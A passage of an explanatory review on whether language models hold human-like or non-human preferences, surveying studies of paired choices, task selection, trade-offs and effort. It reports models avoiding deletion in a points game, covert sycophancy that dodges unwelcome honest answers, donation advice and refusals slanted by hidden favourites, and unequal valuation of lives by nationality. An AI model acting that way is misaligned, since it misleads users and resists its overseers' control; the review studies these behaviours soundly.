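# Human-like and non-human preferences in language models: what can be shown and what cannot be ruled out

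## What it means to say that a language model has human-like preferences

A large language model is a computer program that continues text it is given. Researchers study its preferences much as economists study people's, by asking it to choose between two options, over many pairs. Larger models choose fairly consistently, and many of their choices resemble human ones. Claims that a model has human-like preferences are based on results of this kind, which cover only the questions researchers asked.

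Saving lives is a good example. The Moral Machine, an experiment about self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision, gathered 40 million decisions from people around the world. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine factors from the experiment, including whether the car spares more characters or fewer. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of such scenarios to language models in 75 configurations. If a model chose to save more lives in every question of this sort, its choices would suggest that it prefers saving more lives to fewer, as most people do. They would not show what it would choose if the two groups came from different countries, or if the alternative to saving a life were something other than a life.

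Researchers have asked both questions of real models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between outcomes such as different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country $X$ they then fitted a curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives and $U$ is a utility, a number fitted so that larger differences predict more consistent choices. If $a_X$ is positive, utility rises with $N$, and the model prefers more lives to fewer within every single country. The constants can still differ between countries. The number of American lives that balances one Japanese life solves $a_{US} \ln N + b_{US} = b_{JP}$, and nothing in the shape of the curves forces the answer to be one. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it was roughly ten. As for alternatives that are not lives, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports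 that in contrived settings models chose a piece of text over saving a human life, after automated search had shaped the text to be as strongly preferred as possible. A test that only ever compared more lives with fewer would have missed both results.

### Preferences and contexts

A preference here means a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not it involves feeling. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *AI Revealed Preferences* so that they can study choices without first deciding whether AI systems are conscious.

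They also distinguish stated from revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when its answer has no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, asking models which of two states of the world they would prefer and accepting only "A" or "B" as a reply. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must then carry out the choice or experience its consequences. Wang and colleagues, for example, had models choose between sorting a shorter or a longer list of words and then sort the list they had picked. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ, and there is no reason to assume that a model's coincide.

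A model's context is everything it receives before it chooses, including instructions, the conversation so far, tools and any assigned role. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) writes preferences as a function $P(x, y, y')$, which takes a context $x$ and two responses and returns a number between 0 and 1. The paper is about people's preferences, but the notation works equally well for models if we read the number as the probability that the model chooses $y$ over $y'$. In this notation, a preference is always relative to a context, so the number may change when $x$ changes.

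A language model's preference is human-like if it matches the preferences of a named group of people, in a stated respect and within a stated margin. It is non-human if it is stable and falls outside the range found among humans facing the same choice.

### Why training could produce human-like choices, and where it might not

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, such as books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting this text well requires some model of the people in it. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story well, a language model must represent what each of them wants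 and knows. Researchers call the pre-trained model a base model, and it can continue text in the manner of many characters.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they like. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the methods may include curated example conversations, rewards learned from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the Assistant should behave. The character a model presents is its persona. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines one persona from those the model has already learned to simulate.

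Both stages give some reason to expect human-like choices, since the text records what people chose and why, and the feedback records what people approve of. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds experimental support. It reports that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters could give the Assistant those characters' traits, even though the stories were not about the Assistant.

The expectation is weaker than it looks, because the training text, though written by people, includes characters who are not people. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about concealing its secret goal, the model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the stock goal of a runaway AI in discussions of AI risk. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the related worry that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers and that its values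 come from whatever those fragments contain.

Human feedback has gaps of its own. It usually covers a limited part of the space of contexts, and outside that part, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* points out, the data do not directly constrain what a learned model of human preferences will favour. Feedback also rewards the answers that people want from an assistant, which may not be the answers they would give themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out the consequence. The standard training objective turns a starting model $\pi_0$ into

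$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ measures how much people like response $y$ and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose that the starting model already reproduces the spread of human answers perfectly. Then any reward that favours some answers over others moves it away from that spread, and only a constant reward leaves it in place. A starting model that is off target could in principle move closer, but only if the reward encodes exactly the correction it needs. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence that real human preferences do so.

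The loss also appears in experiments on behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small (between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the type of post-training), but for instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A model that the researchers trained on human experimental data improved on tasks it had not seen, so the loss is not inevitable.

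Takemoto found that the distance between a model's moral choices and the human average fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. This need not conflict with the results of Binz and colleagues, who compared post-trained models with their own base models and used different tasks, whereas Takemoto mainly compared post-trained models of different sizes. Larger models may well come closer to people on life-and-death dilemmas while assistant training makes them somewhat less human-like on other tasks.

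Even if the persona is thoroughly human-like, it may not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether the model has any source of agency beyond the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* examines how reliably a model stays in character. Both doubts apply more to unusual contexts than to ordinary ones.

### What a non-human preference is not

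A non-human preference need not be harmful, and a harmful one need not be non-human. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested ten models as travel agents, and nine of them picked options that spare animals significantly less often than chance would. That is bad for the animals, but people buy tickets to bullfights too. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, used automated search to produce images that models strongly prefer and that look like noise to people. A liking for such an image harms nobody by itself, and it is hard to think of a human group that shares it. (The case is less clean than it sounds. Models describe some of these images as kittens or as a smiling woman with a baby, so one could also call this an ordinary human taste combined with a very odd way of seeing.)

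Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, emphasized this distinction in a December 2025 talk. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will behave strangely on some inputs. It takes further argument to show that they will do so on the inputs that matter, and still more to show that the result would be catastrophic. Being human-like does not guarantee safety either, since few people would be comfortable with a human who held unlimited power.

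Some of a model's choices reflect errors rather than preferences. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested strongly tended to choose whichever option was in a particular position, in some cases with a probability of about 0.76 or more when the options were otherwise equal. If a model picks a poem over a spreadsheet and then, with the order swapped, picks the spreadsheet over the poem, it has shown no preference between the two. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, which the analysis can remove.

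Non-human preferences are harder to distinguish from unusual human ones. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models strongly reject harming some people for the benefit of others and strongly endorse caring about everyone impartially. This combination matched neither the average of a sample of ordinary people nor any particular moral theory. But an average doesn't show how much individual answers vary, and it would be surprising if nobody held both views. Until a comparison shows that people do not answer this way, the models' position can only be called uncommon. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, because people also favour some nationalities over others.

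### Two claims and the asymmetry between them

Let $T$ be the set of contexts in which researchers have observed a model's choices, and $X$ the set of all contexts the model could be given. The statement that the model has human-like preferences can mean two quite different things.

The existential claim is that the model's preferences match human ones in some contexts, namely those in $T$. The universal negative is that the model has no stable non-human preference in any context in $X$.

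Ordinary experiments can support the existential claim, since a careful team can supply the comparison group, margin and repetitions it needs. Experiments can refute the universal negative but not prove it. If the team finds a single context outside $T$ in which the model reliably makes a choice that no human group makes, the universal negative is false, however many good results came before. This finding does not affect the existential claim about $T$. If the team instead finds human-like choices in a million further contexts, it can extend the existential claim to those contexts. The universal negative is still unproven, because a model with a non-human preference in some other context could have given the same million answers.

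The model in the opening example always saves more lives, which supports the claim that its preferences are human-like when it compares more lives with fewer. It could still value lives in one country far more than lives in another, or value a piece of text more than a life.

Refuting the claim that a model's preferences are human-like also takes more than one odd answer. The model must make the same choice when someone repeats the question or reorders the options, and that choice must lie outside the human range, which requires data on humans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured no human baseline and therefore cannot quantify how far their models' preferences diverge from those of people. One of their main findings is an aversion to tedious work, which people have too.

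### Impossible, infeasible, unlikely

The fact that nobody can prove that the model has no non-human preferences does not mean that it probably has some, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The question involves at least three separate claims.

A list of observed choices that leaves out some contexts cannot by itself prove a universal negative, such as the claim that a model has no non-human preferences. This limit is logical, so it applies to any model, however long the list is.

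A complete list would escape that objection. Any actual model accepts a limited amount of input built from a finite set of symbols, so it has a finite number of possible contexts, and in principle someone could test them all. Because models answer with some randomness, even this would establish the result only up to a small statistical error. In practice, testing every context would take an infeasible amount of time, money and computing power. Takemoto describes the combinations of the nine Moral Machine factors alone as effectively infinite, and those make up only one family of dilemmas.

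Whether the universal negative is unlikely to be true depends on the evidence, not on logic or on how hard it is to test. A drug company cannot prove that its product will never harm anyone who takes it, but serious harm from a mild, well-studied drug may still be very improbable. For language models, the evidence is mixed. Training on human text makes human-like choices more likely across a wide range of contexts, including many that nobody has tested. But the images that look like noise to people make it doubtful that this range includes every context, at least for the models that prefer them.

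## Whether a model's choices express preferences at all

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it favours neither, so a single answer is weak evidence of a preference. Researchers therefore ask about the same options many times, in different orders and combinations, and check whether the answers are consistent. For capable models, they usually are. It is less clear whether these models would rank the options the same way if they could decline to choose, or whether they would act to bring about the outcomes they rank highest.

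### From single answers to a ranking

In a paired-choice experiment, the researcher takes two options from a list of outcomes, tasks or questions, labels them A and B, and asks the model to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If the model picks a ceramic mug over a pet parrot in 15 of the 20 answers, the estimated probability that it prefers the mug is 75%.

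Twenty answers still leave a lot of noise. A program that flips a coin for each answer will rarely split them exactly ten to ten, and its more frequent answer will get about 59% of them on average. Mazeika and colleagues measured an average of 58.7% for such a program and 90.3% for GPT-4o.

Comparing every option with every other soon becomes expensive. A list of 500 options contains 124,750 pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues sample about $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ options, which is roughly 9,000 pairs for a list of that length, and rely on a utility model to predict the rest. They use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

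$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the two means are equal, the probability is one half. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Wang and colleagues use the simpler Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single number. They report these numbers on the Elo scale, familiar from chess ratings, on which an option that leads another by $d$ points wins with probability

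$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 600 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-1.5})$, or about 97%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%.

The order of the options needs its own term, so Wang and colleagues add a number $\alpha$ to the lead of whichever option is in a given position. If $\alpha$ is 200 points in favour of the first position and one option is really 100 points better than the other, the model will pick the better option 85% of the time when it comes first but only 36% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who always put it second would conclude that the model preferred the worse option. Averaging over both orders gives 60%, which is close to the 64% expected without a position effect.

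The researcher can then test how consistent the choices are by holding back some of the comparisons and checking whether the fitted utilities predict them. The researcher can also look for cycles, in which the model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, since no set of utilities can reproduce them. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular.

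Passing both checks does not show what produced the ranking. A program that always picked the option earlier in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and its held-out choices would be easy to predict. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this rule for five frontier models. The models could rank possible donation recipients alphabetically when asked, but the alphabetical order was unrelated to the order of preference. Rankings built from pairwise choices also agreed closely with rankings that the models wrote out in one go, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

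### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out preferences, compared with 50.3% for the random responder. Across models, this accuracy correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at about 0.76. Cycles became rarer as models grew and fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

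They also tested choices under uncertainty. If a model's utilities work as decision theory assumes, the utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\, U(o_i).$$

Under expected utility theory, the utility of a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should lie exactly halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. The gap between a gamble's utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of about −0.87. The gap also shrank when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility.

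Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results rule out that the answers are random. The further claim that the models are acquiring goals of their own needs different evidence, because the study deals almost entirely with stated preferences.

### When the model may decline to choose

The format of the question matters a good deal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, using the 11 countries from the original exchange rates. They asked about every pair in both directions and gave the model either a four-point rating scale, which required it to lean towards one country, or a five-point scale with a middle option labelled "No preference".

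GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues infer that the forced choice largely produced the ranking, and that such answers do not reveal a stable preference in the model.

The result fits Mazeika and colleagues' own observation that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, and that the ranking appears only in the aggregate of many forced choices. One explanation is that GPT-4o is indifferent, and some trivial association breaks the tie when it has to choose. Another is that it leans towards some countries but learned in training to say that all lives are equal whenever the format allows.

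The standard way economists distinguish indifference from a hidden preference is to improve one option slightly. If a model is indifferent between saving one person in Japan and one in the United States, it should choose the Americans once a second is added. At the estimated exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, it would still choose the person in Japan. This suggests that the model is not merely breaking a tie, though the rate comes from fitted curves and any errors in them would affect it. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country and did not estimate exchange rates, so they leave this question open. They also studied only one ranking in one model, so we can't assume that offering a neutral option would eliminate every other ranking. For example, a model that says it has no preference between nationalities might still reliably choose a poem over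 a spreadsheet.

Other experiments by Khan and colleagues give more general grounds for caution. They gave five models survey questions on social and political attitudes and changed only the presentation, such as by listing the possible answers from "not at all important" upwards instead of downwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries' average answers. In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. When the models were asked to give reasons before rating, the results shifted by 0.770 for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Some apparent preferences therefore depend much less on format than others, and researchers cannot tell which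 by testing a single format. Khan and colleagues do not regard such evaluations as invalid in principle, but they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and actively try to overturn their own findings.

GPT-4o picks the neutral answer when there is one and favours some countries when there is none. Both are facts about the model, so it would be a mistake to report the favouritism as what GPT-4o "really" values, or to assume that the model will stay neutral in a setting that offers no way to abstain.

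### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues studied revealed preferences instead. They ran three experiments on 20 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then carried it out.

The first experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one exactly twice the size. Half of the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms. A model that only avoids long answers would choose the short version of both kinds, so the experiment measured how much more often models chose it for tedious tasks than for creative ones, at equal output length. Most models chose it more often for tedious tasks, and the difference tended to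 be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among models that do not reason, though the second figure could be chance ($p = 0.10$).

In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 of their own, which they call "leisure" questions. To write these, they first let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model work out questions that such texts would answer well. The label is a little misleading, since answering a leisure question is as much work as answering any other. When the 20 models each wrote 20 essays on subjects of their own choosing, a classifier labelled 84% of them "contemplative", and memory, attention and silence were among the common themes.

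Almost every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of real ones, often by hundreds of Elo points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments scored strongly negative for all 20 models. The best and worst categories were typically more than 600 points apart. However, a language model helped write the leisure questions, while members of the public wrote the rest. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, part of their apparent preference for leisure may be a preference for polished prose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a preference may follow some feature that correlates with their labels.

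Wang and colleagues then broke the questions down by 15 features. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. With the other features held constant, a high value on this one lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce an even chance of being chosen to about 14%. Obscenity lowered it by 463 points, which reduces an even chance to about 6%. The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome answers covert sycophancy, because the model answers a different question instead of telling people what they would rather not hear. A user who asks only one question would never notice. The estimate depends on feature labels that the models themselves supplied, and the labels from different models agreed only moderately.

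The third experiment used GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. The models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest, and real estate, retail and finance low. Wang and colleagues cut each answer off at 300 tokens to save money, but without telling the models, so they had to choose as if they would do the whole job. The models agreed with each other less than they did on questions, with rank correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, compared with a median of 0.79 for questions.

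These results partly confirm that coherence grows with capability. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles ($r = -0.67$). When Wang and colleagues removed the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened only to −0.60, although the rank correlation was no longer significant. On the work tasks it weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models, since a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair definition of coherence, but part of the trend on work tasks may then come from more capable models learning to ignore the order of the options, which is unrelated to what they think of the tasks.

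It is also unclear whether a model's choice of task shows more than an expectation of doing it well. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on preferences and motivation discussed below, the author suggests that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of its performance. This could explain why models favour technical work, on which many of them were heavily trained. It explains the Quora results less well, since models there preferred abstract reflection to troubleshooting, and it is not obvious why a model should expect to do badly at sorting words.

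### Trade-offs against a cost

If a model dislikes something, it should dislike a larger amount of it more, and at some point it should give up something else to avoid it. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests this with a simple game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, with the stated goal of earning as many as it can. In five versions, choosing 3 also brings a penalty the model might want to avoid, at an intensity from 0 to 10. The penalties are less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth version offers free time for choosing 2.

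Eight models played each version 50 times at each of the 11 intensities. Mikaelson and colleagues then fitted the probability of choosing 3 to the intensity:

$$\log\frac{P(3)}{1 - P(3)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{intensity}.$$

If $\beta_1$ is negative, the model gives up points more often as the penalty grows. The switching point, at which it is equally likely to take the points or give them up, is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a switching point of 4.5 for deletion. It accepted the risk of deletion until that risk reached 50%.

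Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a preference as coherent only if the effect was sufficiently large and moved in one direction across the whole scale. Only five combinations (10.4%) met this standard. The change was gradual in one of them and abrupt in the other four. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which matches the four abrupt cases alone.) Another 17 combinations showed what the researchers call a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none.

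These numbers look hard to reconcile with the high coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported, especially as both studies tested GPT-4o, which met the game's standard in only one of six categories. The difference is partly due to what each test requires. A utility model of outcomes requires only a stable order and tolerates some noise, while the game requires a steady response to small changes in a penalty. A language model can therefore rank outcomes reliably without responding steadily in the game.

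A model can also fail the requirement for steady movement by chance. With 50 answers at each intensity, a model whose true probability of choosing 3 fell by exactly a tenth at every step would still show at least one reversal more often than not. Several of the "weak" cases look like this. When the penalty was restricted capabilities, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points over the scale, but unevenly, so the case counted as weak.

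A model that makes no trade-offs may still have preferences. The prompt tells the model to maximise points, so a model that chooses 3 every time is following that instruction consistently and would pass any test for cyclic preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly responded to most of the penalties but gave up the points as soon as there was any risk of deletion. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this to a narrow safety mechanism rather than an integrated set of values. It could equally reflect a simple ranking in which avoiding deletion matters more than points, and points matter more than everything else.

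They also considered whether a model might avoid deletion only because a deleted player earns no more points. To test this, they told the models that it was the final round, so surviving it could not earn them any more points. The responses did not fit a pure strategy of collecting points, but they did not reveal a unified set of preferences either. Overall, some models do respond to penalties, but mostly unevenly, and their responses differ considerably from one kind of penalty to the next.

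### Whether preferred outcomes improve the work

People usually put effort into things they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models do the same. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of options, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The options were political policies and numbers of lives saved, where the lives differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by the usual standard these preferences were coherent.

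The models then took part in writing competitions. In one example, the model had to write an essay of 250 to 400 words in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes. According to the prompt, if the essay won, a sponsor would pay for a conservation project estimated to save 60 giant pandas, an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking. A second prompt was identical except that the prize was an outcome from the bottom third. The other tasks were grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair of texts without being told what the prizes were.

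If the models worked harder for outcomes they prefer, the texts written for those outcomes should win more than half the time. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judges to see whether anything could change the quality of the writing. The table leaves out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
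|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make the greatest possible effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking the models for more effort improved it in 25 of them, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice.

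Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, as they should have if the prizes had been too small. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better work than no prize. The appeal for effort did improve the writing, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. Letting them reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. The interval reaches 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible, but the study would have detected one as large as that of the appeal for effort.

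The results for harmful outcomes are harder to interpret. When a win would fund something like research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, the models sometimes refused, and the texts they did produce were worse than usual. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which reports on the same experiment, mentions a similar effect among policies. In the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, apparently because the models did worse work for the policies they ranked lowest. If that is right, models may put less effort into what they reject without putting extra effort into what they favour. That would be a one-sided kind of motivation, and it could also be a milder form of trained refusal.

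Nobody has run the same competition with people. A reader of the post asked about this, and its author agreed that human data would be useful. Most people would like 60 pandas to be saved, but we don't know whether that would lead them to write a noticeably better essay about bike lanes.

### Whether the models believed the stakes

Another reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. If so, the experiment would show only that models do not work harder for imaginary pandas, which is unsurprising and is little evidence of whether they would work harder for real ones.

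The author gave two answers. First, the harmful outcomes appeared in exactly the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work, so the models were not ignoring the prize. Second, the models rarely expressed suspicion when they wrote out their reasoning, and two other language models asked to assess that reasoning found signs of belief much more often than signs of doubt.

The first answer shows that the models processed the text about the prize, but not that they believed it. A description of bioweapons could disrupt a model's writing through its safety training even if the model regarded the competition as fiction. The second answer addresses belief more directly, but it relies on what the models wrote down, and only some of the experiments had them reason. The author accepts that the problem may grow with more capable models, which would need carefully designed prompts. For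 the seven models in the experiment, disbelief seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but nobody has ruled it out.

The same objection applies at least as strongly to the game that Mikaelson and colleagues used, because a threat of deletion inside a one-question number game is not very convincing. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are less open to this objection, because the consequence is the task itself. The model has to sort the words in the same reply, even if it suspects that it is being tested.

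### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for effects of preference in more ordinary behaviour. They had five models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. Then, in separate queries, they asked the models for donation advice and for help with other tasks. The separation matters because a model that has just named its favourite might repeat the name only to be consistent.

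The advice followed the preferences almost perfectly. When a user asked which of two entities to support, the rank correlation with the model's own preferences was between 0.94 and 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000, it was between 0.80 and 0.91. One could object that asking a model what it prefers and asking it where to send money are nearly the same question. As evidence of motivation the result is therefore weak. It is still important in practice, because the advice goes to someone who may act on it and who has no idea that the model has favourites. (To reduce refusals in the comparisons of two entities, the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to draw on their own preferences.)

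Refusals showed a similar pattern. All five models more often declined to give advice on donations when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models explained nearly all their refusals involving the best-liked entities by saying that the choice was a personal one for the user. They gave that reason in only 51–61% of refusals involving the least-liked entities, and appealed to neutrality more often. Someone reading a single refusal would see a reasonable explanation and could not tell that the model would have answered a question about a different charity.

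The models' preferences did not consistently predict their performance. The models answered reading-comprehension questions after being told that correct answers would earn a donation for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were tiny. In one of the two models that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On more complex tasks requiring tools, including cybersecurity challenges, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but they tested only ten entities per model and warn that they could easily have missed a small one.

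They offer two explanations for the weak results on performance. Training for helpfulness may suppress the influence of preferences when the model is helping someone, and that influence could reappear where the training has less effect. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text that shape what a model says about a charity but give it no goal to pursue. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first is more worrying.

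Earlier work on AI welfare by Tagliabue and Dung (2025) also compared what a model says with what it does, using verbal and behavioural tests of its preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues draw on that work to set a demanding standard for a genuine preference. Statements and behaviour should correlate across conditions, and any departures should reflect a recognisable trade-off rather than random variation. The preferences over charities meet the correlation requirement for advice but clearly fail it for accuracy.

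### Consistency, consequences and motivation

The evidence is strongest for preference in the sense of consistent choice. Several teams have fitted utilities to the choices of many models and predicted further choices with high accuracy. But these rankings hold for a particular way of asking. Adding a neutral option eliminated one of the best-known examples, and nobody has tried the same change on most of the others.

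There is also good evidence, mainly from Wang and colleagues, that models make consistent choices when they have to act on them. The consequences in these experiments are mild, since a choice only determines which piece of text results. For a language model, though, acting mostly consists of producing text, and the advice and refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded are actions in the same sense.

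There is little evidence so far that models want the outcomes they rank highly, in the sense that they will work for them. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this motivation under conditions that would have revealed a substantial effect, and did not find one. They did not test the largest models, and they note that such motivation could still appear in other settings or in future systems.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That is right about the concern that a model might quietly work towards its favourite outcomes while doing something else, but it does not cover cases where a user asks the model to choose. A user who asks which charity deserves the money gets the model's ranking, whether or not the model would have written a better essay for its favourite. Consistent choices are therefore enough reason to ask how closely a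 model's preferences match people's.

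## When a model's preference counts as human-like

Most people would rather sort a short list of words than a long one. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested seem to share this dislike of tedious work. Whether this makes their preference human-like depends on what has to match: the options chosen, the trade-offs between them, the preference's role in guiding action, or its causes.

### Four kinds of likeness

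The easiest likeness to test is whether people and a model choose the same options. Researchers ask both the same question and see whether both pick the short list.

A model and a person are alike in their trade-offs if they would give up similar amounts of one thing to get another. A person might sort 200 words instead of 100 for an extra five pounds, but not for five pence. A model that always chose the shorter list, whatever the pay, would agree with this person whenever the pay was equal, but would value tedium quite differently. Wang and colleagues compared each task only with one twice as long, so their results do not show how much tedium models would accept in exchange for anything else.

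A preference also helps guide action. People who dislike a job put it off, hurry through it, make more mistakes towards the end or write a program to do it for them. A model could always choose to sort a short list of words rather than a long one, yet sort the last word as carefully as the first if given the long list. Zhou and Ackerman found that models write no better when working towards outcomes they rank highly, so we cannot assume that a model's preferences motivate it.

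Finally, the causes may differ. People get bored and tired, and sorting takes time they could use for something else. A language model has no free time to lose. It may choose the short list because its training text contains many complaints about dull work, or because people who gave feedback liked short answers to dull requests.

Even exact agreement on trade-offs is weak evidence of shared causes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent. They then fitted the utility

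$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where a positive $\beta$ means that the model gives up some return to avoid risk. In a further experiment, they retrained a small Llama model towards a $\beta$ of 0.0045, and on portfolios it had not seen in training they measured 0.00456. The target could just as well have come from a retired teacher's savings decisions. The model would then make the teacher's trade-offs because someone had adjusted its weights until it did, although it has no pension to protect.

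The kind of likeness that matters depends on how the model is used. A model used to predict survey answers only needs to pick the same options as people, while one that manages someone's savings also needs to make similar trade-offs.

### Comparing models with people

The dictator game is a standard economic test of generosity in which one player divides a pot of money and offers a share to another. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a version in which the second player may refuse the offer. If the second player refuses, the first keeps the whole pot, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing. Most models tended to offer close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

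To compare these offers with human ones, Cook and colleagues fitted a utility that includes a dislike of inequality:

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha \max(1-2p,\, 0) - \beta \max(2p-1,\, 0).$$

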